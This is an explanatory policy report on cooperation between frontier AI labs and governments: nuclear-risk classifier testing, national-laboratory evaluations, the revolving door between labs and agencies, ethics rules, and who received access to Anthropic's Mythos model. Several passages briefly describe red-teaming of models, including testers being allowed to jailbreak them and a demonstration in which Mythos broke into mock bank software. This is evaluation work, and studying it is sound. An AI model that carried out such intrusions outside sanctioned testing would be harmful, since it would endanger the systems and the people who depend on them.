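Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how many real attempts the classifier missed.

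Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is irrelevant if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She is right that a model can't repeat a document that wasn't in its training data, but it might still combine public facts into something useful to a weapons programme, and the NNSA was well placed to find out. Anthropic published the classifier's scores without saying what the NNSA's testers had found, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier addresses a real danger or is just a sensible precaution.

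Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon then affected the partnership. After Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's technology, the Energy Department began to review all its Anthropic contracts, according to an NNSA spokesperson cited in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). Salem wrote that agencies had six months to phase the technology out, but PBS reported that most had to stop immediately and only the Pentagon had six months.

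*Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) described federally funded laboratories as unsure whether they could keep using the model. The order affected far more people than the nuclear testers, since Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had been making Claude available to its whole staff of about 10,000, as Anthropic (2025) announced. By October 2026 Anthropic was contributing to an Energy Department science programme, but it is not publicly clear whether its nuclear work with the NNSA had continued.

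### OpenAI and Los Alamos

OpenAI's work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the US developed the first atomic bombs, began with biology. OpenAI and Los Alamos wanted to measure how much models that can work with images or sound as well as text would help someone handle a dangerous organism in a laboratory. A written quiz can't measure this because it tests only what a model knows, while success in the laboratory also depends a good deal on technique.

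In January 2025, OpenAI said the purpose of its work with national laboratories was to assess the risk that advanced models could help someone create a bioweapon. That December, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) described studying how scientists could use AI safely in the laboratory. The two aims are compatible, because the same advice on technique could help a student or an attacker. Neither announcement reports results, so it is hard to say what officials learned about the danger.

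The second project put OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists from Livermore and Sandia national laboratories also use. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network in 2025 and was running o3 on it by the end of August, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Scientists can therefore use the model on secret problems that they could not send to an ordinary commercial service. They planned to study how plutonium ages and to work on guardrails against biological threats.

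These scientists can see how well o3 handles problems that OpenAI doesn't know about and so couldn't include in its own tests. But most of the scientists are there to do research, so they may notice a dangerous ability only if it turns up in their own work. What they notice may also be too secret to share with most of OpenAI's staff.

OpenAI got more systematic criticism from the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session". More than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields, evaluated the answers and gave structured feedback. An expert who has worked on a problem for years can spot a plausible-looking mistake that a general tester would miss.

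### The TRAINS taskforce

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce is supposed to make sure that other agencies hear about it if, for example, a Livermore chemist finds a dangerous ability in a model. CAISI's predecessor set up the taskforce in November 2024, and CAISI now chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, which included the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. Members contribute specialists and equipment, develop new tests, and attack models together to find weaknesses.

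By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. CAISI's March slides (NIST, 2026) list only six members, including CAISI. Several agencies may have joined that spring, or the two documents may count departments differently.

Labs benefit because they don't have to work out which agency has the right expert. CAISI can use its agreements to arrange access, and evaluators from other agencies regularly send comments through the taskforce, according to NIST. CAISI can then give the company the results in confidence. Companies also waive the terms of service that forbid testers from jailbreaking their models.

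The slides also list the goal of distributing findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". That means protecting networks for CISA, but it could also mean breaking into them for the NSA. A lab that lets CAISI test its model may have little say over which purpose the findings serve, and might share less if it worried about this.

CAISI's security evaluations focus on cyber, chemical and biological abilities. The NNSA's separate work covers nuclear weapons, where the most important knowledge is especially hard to share.

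### The Genesis Mission

The White House announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it and aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). OpenAI signed a memorandum with the department that December. The memorandum allows them to exchange technical expertise and discuss possible projects, such as work on fusion energy, but leaves the details of each project to a later agreement.

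The programme has grown quickly and now involves more than a dozen federal agencies. On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to its consortium. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that Nvidia committed $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google also contributed. Chipmakers committed well over half of the total, so much of the new contact may be about hardware and computing time, with little discussion of what frontier models can do.

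The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. Companies were the most common type of participant in the first 278 team awards, ahead of universities and the national laboratories, partly because the rules required large teams to include a private partner.

The mission could bring lab engineers together with far more government scientists than the nuclear tests did, but its purpose is to speed up research. A scientist who finds that a model is unexpectedly good at designing toxins would have to recognise this as a security matter and know whom to tell. The donated tools could also make the Energy Department a less critical judge, because its scientists may come to depend on them.

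### What the closer work adds, and its limits

In an ordinary briefing, officials hear about a danger after someone at the lab has noticed it. The NNSA's testers could help find dangers themselves, because they knew which nuclear information was dangerous. Candour from Anthropic could not have replaced that knowledge. The findings were also easier to believe because the government's own experts had produced them.

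Regular contact also mattered because Anthropic's engineers and the NNSA went through several rounds of testing and correction, which would be hard to fit into a meeting with a cabinet secretary. Anthropic thought the hardest part was bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company, and people who have done that once can probably do it faster the next time. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other labs could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

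The work was slow and covered a single risk. About 16 months passed between the first nuclear tests and the announcement of the classifier in August 2025. A similar list of warning signs for biological weapons would need different specialists, and a classifier for nuclear conversations can't detect a new attack on encryption. TRAINS can connect the right specialists, but they still have to do the work for each risk.

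The models were also fairly old. Claude 3 Sonnet was already public when the NNSA began testing it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been out for about five months when Axios reported on the extended tests. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos announced that it was running o3. Moving a model into a classified environment takes time because the government has to approve the system and the people who will use it.

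The delay isn't inevitable, because CAISI's agreements allow classified tests of unreleased models. Tests of old models can also remain useful. The signs of a dangerous nuclear conversation don't change much when a company releases a better model, so a classifier built from those signs can help protect the next one. But tests of an old model can't reveal an ability that only its successor has. Even a full year of testing Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 wouldn't have shown NNSA staff what Mythos would be able to do two years later.

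## People who move between labs and government

Scientists at a national laboratory have to learn how a company's model behaves from the outside, but a government can also hire someone who has built such models. Labs, in turn, can hire people who have run government agencies. These people bring technical judgment, such as a sense of which test results should cause worry, and they know whom to contact. They may also still feel loyal to their old employer or own shares in it.

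If a lab warns that its new model can break into hospital networks, an official who used to test models can tell whether the claim is plausible and what to ask next. A lab employee who used to work at the White House can get the warning to the right person the same day. But an official who still owns shares in the lab, or hopes to work there next year, has a reason to treat it leniently.

Movers usually can't bring secrets with them, since confidentiality agreements and secrecy laws still bind them after they leave.

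| Person | Earlier post | Later post | Date of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of alignment research, OpenAI (to 2021) | Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute | April 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research team leader, Google DeepMind | Research director, UK AISI | April 2024 |
| Jade Leung | Governance lead, OpenAI (to 2023) | UK AISI; also prime minister's AI adviser | Adviser from August 2025 |
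| Collin Burns | Technical staff, Anthropic | Director, CAISI | April 2026, for four days |
| Cédric O | French digital minister (to 2022) | Adviser and shareholder, Mistral | 2023 |
| Paul Nakasone | Director, NSA | Board member, OpenAI | June 2024 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute | Head of beneficial deployments, Anthropic | After February 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | White House National Security Council | Head of national security policy, Anthropic | By February 2026 |
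| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister (to 2024) | Adviser, Anthropic and Microsoft | October 2025 |
| George Osborne | UK chancellor (to 2016) | Head of OpenAI for Countries | Announced December 2025 |

### Lab researchers in government

Christiano worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback. He left about three years before joining the government and founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, in between. Few career civil servants could have done his government job, which, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, was to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that bear on national security.

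Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he took his first government job, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. According to his later essay, *Reflections on AISI*, officials asked him within days of his arrival to check the technical details in the wording of the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. Someone who has worked in a lab is more likely to notice a promise that sounds strict but requires very little. But Google, which owns DeepMind, was one of the companies making the promises, so Irving also had a possible conflict of interest. There is no sign that he favoured his old employer.

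Leung worked on governance and policy at OpenAI, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She was already UK AISI's chief technology officer when the prime minister made her his adviser, and she kept that job. Under the terms in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she reported directly to him and to the technology secretary. So a worrying test result could reach the prime minister through someone who understood how the testers had got it.

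That route depended heavily on Leung, who gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The government had not yet named a new adviser when it announced the change. She stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to a government AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving has also announced that he is leaving to start a nonprofit in California, though he will continue to advise AISI.

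In Washington, CAISI has had the expertise but not the same access. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff, including Christiano, as some of the strongest there, but says its tests had little influence on the June export controls. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI also has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so its better connections can't explain all of the difference.

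### The removal of Collin Burns

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to run CAISI.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the department's account on 23 April. While Burns was still onboarding, the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell originally wrote that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction removed this, perhaps because the department didn't think he had properly joined.

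Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to the Washington Post's anonymous sources. Slashdot's summary of the report, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), says that his past work for Anthropic concerned officials and that some senior figures at the White House had not heard about his selection in advance. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, also citing the Post, says the White House acted after realising where he used to work.

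These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a new federal employee can easily still be onboarding on the fourth day and "a different direction" could cover almost any reason. They conflict mainly over who made the decision. The Post's version explains more, because the department praised Fall's scientific leadership without saying why it had picked Burns first. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court at the time. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to provide the specific justification by 1 September.

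Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, and had been "rewarded by his country with a punch in the face". If Burns did give up the stock, he had already dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest, and only his employment history remained.

Federal ethics rules have a narrower remedy for ties to a recent employer. For a year, an official normally stays out of matters in which that employer is a party, unless an ethics officer authorises the work. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos was the most urgent model CAISI had to deal with. A director who couldn't work on it would have been of limited use, and giving him special permission would have attracted suspicion. The administration could reasonably have decided against Burns for those reasons before it hired him, but the reported objections were about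 his ties to Anthropic in general.

After what happened to him, a lab employee considering the same job has to think about both giving up stock and possibly losing the post within a week. Fall himself lasted only three months, according to Rozen. CAISI still had no permanent director in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

### Former officials at the labs

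Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute and oversaw its 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. She therefore knew what government testers look for and had dealt with her future employer on the government's behalf. No public evidence suggests that she treated Anthropic leniently, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the institute at the same time. Her title at Anthropic suggests that she works more on socially useful applications than on lobbying.

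Chhabra's knowledge is more directly useful to a lab in Washington. From 2021 to 2025 he coordinated US strategy for technology competition with China, and he led the development of export control policy, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. USCC's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026), from a congressional commission on China, lists him as Anthropic's head of national security policy. So when Anthropic's own models came under controls in June 2026, the company had apparently already hired someone who had shaped US policy on such controls. His expertise didn't prevent them, but it may have helped the company respond.

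Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, writes that Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden officials, including Kelly, may have added to the bad feeling between the company and Trump's technology advisers. When a lab hires former officials for their connections, those connections can count against it after an election.

The labs have since recruited from Trump's side too. According to a Chinese news report, Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials that year, one of them to its board, and OpenAI had at least three. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had hired Ball, who designed Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team, two months after he defended Burns.

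Some former officials are valuable to labs for their expertise, even if they no longer have access to people in government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs have been recruiting from US intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign spies. Former counterintelligence officers know how spies approach employees. Nakasone, a retired general, brought similar knowledge when he joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in 2024, four months after stepping down as NSA director. OpenAI had already recruited him when Trump's 2026 order gave the NSA director a say over covered models, although he could not have known when he joined that this would happen.

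Politicians who join labs bring less technical knowledge but a wider range of contacts. Sunak already knew Amodei from their May 2023 meeting in London. Osborne's job is to work with governments that want OpenAI's technology and data centres, and as a former finance minister he knows how a cabinet approves spending.

Cédric O has the clearest financial interest. He became an adviser to Mistral, France's leading AI lab, around its founding in 2023, about a year after he left the government. That year he campaigned against strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and the French government took a similar position. The French press reported that his original stake cost €176 and was worth about €23 million by the end of the year. His campaign may not have changed much, since France had its own reasons to protect a promising national company, but the ministers who heard from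 him were listening to someone with a lot of money at stake.

#### How many people have moved

The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that wants future Democratic administrations to avoid hiring from the AI industry, has made the largest public count. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), first published on 3 August, began with 98 former senior officials and soon passed 100. OpenAI had hired the most, with 22.

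The count covers the whole industry, including Meta and Amazon, so it overstates the number who went to frontier labs. It leaves out Trump's officials and everyone who moved from industry into government. The group acknowledges that the Trump administration may have forced out some nonpolitical officials who had planned to stay. Those people needed new jobs and a growing industry had them, which is different from courting a future employer while in office.

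### Conflict-of-interest and cooling-off rules

US law mostly limits what former officials may say to the government, and leaves them fairly free to choose an employer.

| Who | What they may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Any former executive-branch employee | Contact the government on someone else's behalf, to influence it, about a specific contract, case or agreement they worked on substantially | Permanently |
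| Any former executive-branch employee | Do the same about specific matters that were under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Senior officials | Contact their old department or agency to seek official action for someone else | One year |
| Cabinet members and others of the highest rank | Contact their old department, or top appointees anywhere in the executive branch, for the same purpose | Two years |
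| Three- and four-star officers | Lobby the Defense Department | Two years |

The permanent ban would probably stop Kelly from contacting the government on Anthropic's behalf about the 2024 testing agreement. It generally wouldn't stop her from explaining to colleagues how officials think about such agreements. It also wouldn't cover most of Chhabra's work on export controls, because a general policy isn't a matter between specific parties. The limits on lobbying the Pentagon didn't prevent Nakasone from advising OpenAI on security.

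A different criminal law bars people still in office from taking part in a particular matter that would have a direct and predictable effect on their own financial interests. Those include the interests of a spouse, a minor child, an organisation where the official is a director, and a company with which the official is negotiating for a job, though merely hoping for a future job doesn't count.

This law is a serious obstacle for lab employees, because much of their pay comes as shares. An official can stay out of matters that affect the shares, but at CAISI that could mean staying out of most of the work. Otherwise the official has to sell the shares. The government can issue a certificate that defers the tax on a required sale, but it can't replace shares that an employee forfeits by leaving early.

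The official's superiors can also grant a waiver if they judge the interest too small to affect the official's integrity. Waivers matter most for special government employees, who can keep outside jobs and are expected to work for the government no more than 130 days a year. David Sacks was a special government employee while he advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. He received waivers in both fields, which let him help set policy for an industry in which he had invested. Unlike most private phone calls, a waiver creates a document that journalists can request.

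Christiano's second move led to a recusal that limits his work in government. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, while still a senior adviser at CAISI. The Foundation's announcement describes his CAISI job as current and says in a footnote that he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. It also says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) is less precise, reporting that he joined both boards and describing his government job in the past tense.

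The recusal covers OpenAI's rivals as well as OpenAI, which answers the most obvious objection. But it also keeps him from evaluating those companies' models, and evaluating models is CAISI's main job and the reason the government wanted him. In return, someone who has tested many companies' models now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. That could be a good exchange for the public if the committee can stop a release and he is willing to vote to stop one.

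Britain relies on advice to regulate the jobs that ministers and senior officials take after leaving office. For two years, they are supposed to consult an independent body before they take a job, and it usually recommends that they don't lobby the government during that time. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments did this work until October 2025, when the government closed it and divided its functions between two other watchdogs. The committee could publish its disapproval but couldn't punish anyone.

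Its advice to Sunak, published that month, told him not to lobby the government for Anthropic or Microsoft until two years after he left office. He left in July 2024, so the restriction covered only about the first nine months of the new jobs. The rules no longer applied to Osborne, who had been out of office for more than nine years. France's transparency authority can set conditions on a former minister's private work for three years, though many friendships last longer than that.

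### Evidence from research on lobbyists

Economists have tried to separate the value of a former official's contacts from the value of their knowledge. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. They used about a decade of federal disclosure records to track each lobbyist's revenue before and after that member left office.

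Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that when a senator retires or loses an election, lobbyists who once worked for that senator lose an average of 24% of their revenue. For a lobbyist bringing in $500,000 a year, that would be a loss of $120,000. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior or sat on more powerful committees. The former aides still knew as much about subjects such as tax law or farming but had lost a powerful acquaintance, which suggests that clients were paying partly for the connection.

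This is good evidence that clients pay for access, because it compares the same person's earnings at different times. Some of the other 76% may also be payment for access rather than expertise, because most lobbyists know more than one politician and the method only measures the loss of one.

Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2014) asked the question more broadly in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* They used campaign donations to identify which politicians a lobbyist was connected to, and lobbying reports to see which subjects the lobbyist worked on. When a politician moved to a committee with a different subject, connected lobbyists tended to switch to that subject too. Someone who had lobbied on health might start lobbying on defence because a friendly senator now dealt with it, which a specialist would be unlikely to do.

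They also found that some lobbyists were specialists whom even politicians of the opposite party were willing to hear. But lobbyists earned a more consistent premium for connections than for expertise. Both studies measure what clients pay for, which may not reflect whether the meetings change officials' minds.

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The two studies should apply fairly directly to these lobbyists, but less well to Chhabra or Nakasone, who hold positions inside a company and have no separate revenue to measure when a friend leaves office. They provide little evidence about Christiano and Irving, who moved into government and whose technical knowledge is much scarcer than a typical lobbyist's.

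The finding that contacts lose value when the people in office change, as when a lobbyist's senator retires, probably does carry over. Anthropic's experience after January 2025 looks like an extreme case, because its Biden-era hires may also have lost it some goodwill with the new administration.

### Expertise and capture

Governments need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked at labs, which pay far more than governments do. An agency that refused to hire them would have to rely more on what companies told it. Irving says he has seen technical research inform important policy choices in many cases, though much of this happens in private. His public example is UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos, which officials in several governments used.

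The opposing worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the authorities to put its interests ahead of the public's. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how this might happen for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, meaning that companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. Seven each mentioned the industry's high status and its influence on the media.

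Movement between jobs isn't among the six most common answers in the interviews, which counts a little against treating it as the main danger. But people who move can contribute to several of those six. A former lab researcher may think first of the risks that people at labs think about, and officials may defer to someone from a famous company. The interviews record what 17 informed people believed before Trump's second term and can't show how often capture occurs.

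Irving's account of how his views changed supports the subtler version of the worry. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He also thinks groupthink helps keep the companies' safety work within a narrow range of strategies. So a researcher with no wish to favour his old employer still brought some of its assumptions into government, and lost them only after spending time in an independent institute.

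The UK AI Security Institute says its leaders have included people from OpenAI and DeepMind, and it has repeatedly found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It therefore doesn't fit the cruder, easier-to-spot kind of capture, in which an agency full of former lab staff avoids embarrassing the labs. Its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and this mix of backgrounds probably helps. Outsiders can't easily check, however, whether the institute neglects some danger because nobody at the labs worried about it. Wei and colleagues recommend building more technical expertise in government and civil society, with independent funding, which would give officials other people to ask.

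Longer cooling-off periods would also help, but they suit people leaving government better than people entering it. Over two years, a former White House official's contacts fade, which is the purpose of the rule. But AI changes quickly, and lab researchers who had to wait two years before evaluating models for the government would be experts on systems no longer in use. Strict limits on leaving may also deter researchers from joining, since they couldn't easily return to industry. A longer lobbying ban that still let former officials return to technical work would avoid much of this problem.

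## Who is told and who is left out

Anthropic told many officials about Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 but let far fewer use it. The dates below are for Mythos Preview unless the table names another version.

| Body | Briefed by Anthropic | Given access |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Unclear | By late April |
| CAISI | Commerce Department by April | Reportedly by late April |
| CISA | By April | June |
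| Technology chiefs of US agencies | 7 and 8 May | Many still had none in June |
| House Homeland Security Committee | Staff on 23 April, members on 13 May | None known |
| UK AISI | Unclear | By 13 April |
| European Commission | Four or five meetings by 11 May | None known |
| ENISA | In talks by early June | Mythos 5, confirmed on 10 September |

### Agencies inside the US government

Axios reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview while its parent, the Defense Department, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. The NSA was one of about 40 organisations with early access, and Anthropic had named only 12 of them.

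CISA wasn't on the list of first users, although Anthropic had briefed it. The omission was strange because companies that run power plants and banks often look to CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first. Axios could not establish the reason, but several are plausible. Anthropic chose the first users and could presumably have included CISA. The White House was resisting wider access by the end of April, and Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials negotiating on behalf of civilian agencies. CISA was also in a weak position to argue for its inclusion. It had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

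CISA got full access in about the second week of June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. On 2 June, Trump signed the order that gave CISA a joint lead on the voluntary framework. The same day, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners for Project Glasswing, as Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reported. Either event could have led to CISA's access, and the timing doesn't show which did. Even then, Cairncross's office had not set clear terms for how CISA should use the model, and the White House was responsible for that part of the delay.

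The White House's role is clearer in the case of the chief information officers, who run individual agencies' computer systems. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* draws on five anonymous sources. One said that many of these officers were "arbitrarily blocked" from models that private companies were already using, and that there was a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic. Another complained of "zero communication" from Cairncross's office. In late April, that office had met separately with technology and security companies and with their trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

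Anthropic itself briefed the technology chiefs on 7 and 8 May, so it was evidently willing to talk to them. But these sources were describing a grievance, and Cairncross's office didn't respond to it. One of the five said the office had lobbied for broader access in some cases. Trump's February order to stop using Anthropic's products would also have made agencies cautious, whatever guidance Cairncross gave them.

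### Briefings to Congress

Congress heard about the new models mostly in closed sessions. On 23 April OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI held several other briefings with House and Senate committees that week.

The committee's members had their own session with Anthropic on 13 May, with a live demonstration of Mythos. It was closed but apparently not classified, since CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Democrats on the committee were asking for a classified one. Some of the people with the most reason to attend missed it, including the committee's top Democrat, Bennie Thompson, the cybersecurity subcommittee's chair, Andy Ogles, who was planning a hearing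 on Mythos, and that subcommittee's senior Democrat. A closed session leaves no public transcript, so absent members have to rely on staff or colleagues to tell them what happened.

The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, later described a closed-door demonstration, possibly the same one, in which Anthropic had Mythos break into a bank's software and take money from customers' accounts. The model then repaired the flaw it had used. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," he said, according to The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026). The bank was presumably a mock-up, and members would have needed to know how well defended it was before drawing conclusions about real banks.

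Members also asked on 13 May whether the government was using Mythos and what CISA's status was. CISA got access about four weeks later, though nobody has publicly linked its access to the questions.

At a public hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to the head of the NSA. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed a milder claim twelve days later, that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. The NSA declined to comment. A model can find a weakness without using it to break in, and the public cannot tell which account is closer to what the NSA's tests showed.

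The labs had been fairly open with Congress about what their models could do, perhaps because an alarming demonstration also advertises the product. Lawmakers had more trouble learning why the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. On 18 June four House members, including leading voices on AI from both parties, wrote to Lutnick to ask what analysis had preceded the controls. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the government had still given no official explanation six days after imposing them.

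### The European Union's wait

A Commission spokesman told reporters that by 11 May officials had met Anthropic "like four or five" times without getting access to Mythos. Anthropic had also turned down a European Parliament committee hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. OpenAI took advantage of this by offering the Commission a model with similar abilities. George Osborne, its head of work with foreign governments, made the offer in a letter, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

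OpenAI gained commercially from looking more helpful than Anthropic, but it did provide the access it offered. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model before it had any version of Anthropic's Mythos. Both companies answer to the US government, so American policy in general can't explain why OpenAI offered access sooner.

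In late April, however, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, according to *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (Lowenkron and Anderson). *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) gives another explanation, from Cambridge researcher Harry Law, that puts more of the responsibility on the company. Law suggested that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. He called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity", in contrast to UK AISI.

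Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank were among those demanding access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed at the end of May to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing. A source told Agence Europe that the Europeans still needed to arrange secure access on their side (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The two sides also had to settle how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used the model, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

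The US export controls of 12 June interrupted these talks. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that on 1 July, the day after the controls ended, the Commission said the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access". ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September.

That was 101 days after Bloomberg reported the offer, and the controls were in force for only 18 of those days. But Washington's influence outlasted the controls. After they ended, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It is unclear how much of the summer was spent getting American approval and how much was spent negotiating terms.

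In July the Parliament's committee finally heard from Anthropic. The committee had asked for the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, concluded that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe". The members mainly wanted to know who would get the model and whether Washington could take it away, which are questions for a policy chief, though an engineer may well know more about how the model behaves.

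The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts the five months ENISA waited for Mythos with the week or so it waited for OpenAI's Astra. The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because OpenAI had just made Astra generally available, while Anthropic has never sold Mythos to the public. ENISA also didn't get the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

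The AI Act's enforcement powers over the most powerful models took effect on 2 August, about five weeks before ENISA got access to Mythos. The Commission had said it would use those powers to get the model if necessary, which may have encouraged Anthropic to finish the negotiations, though the Commission has not said whether it did. ENISA can use the model only for defence, and the AI Office enforces the Act, so ENISA's access doesn't necessarily help the EU judge whether Anthropic is obeying the law.

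### The request to delay British testing

In April, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that other governments then approached Britain to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

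Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the UK's AISI, described its partnership with the US government as "very robust" in an August article for CEPA. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a major model had been kept from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

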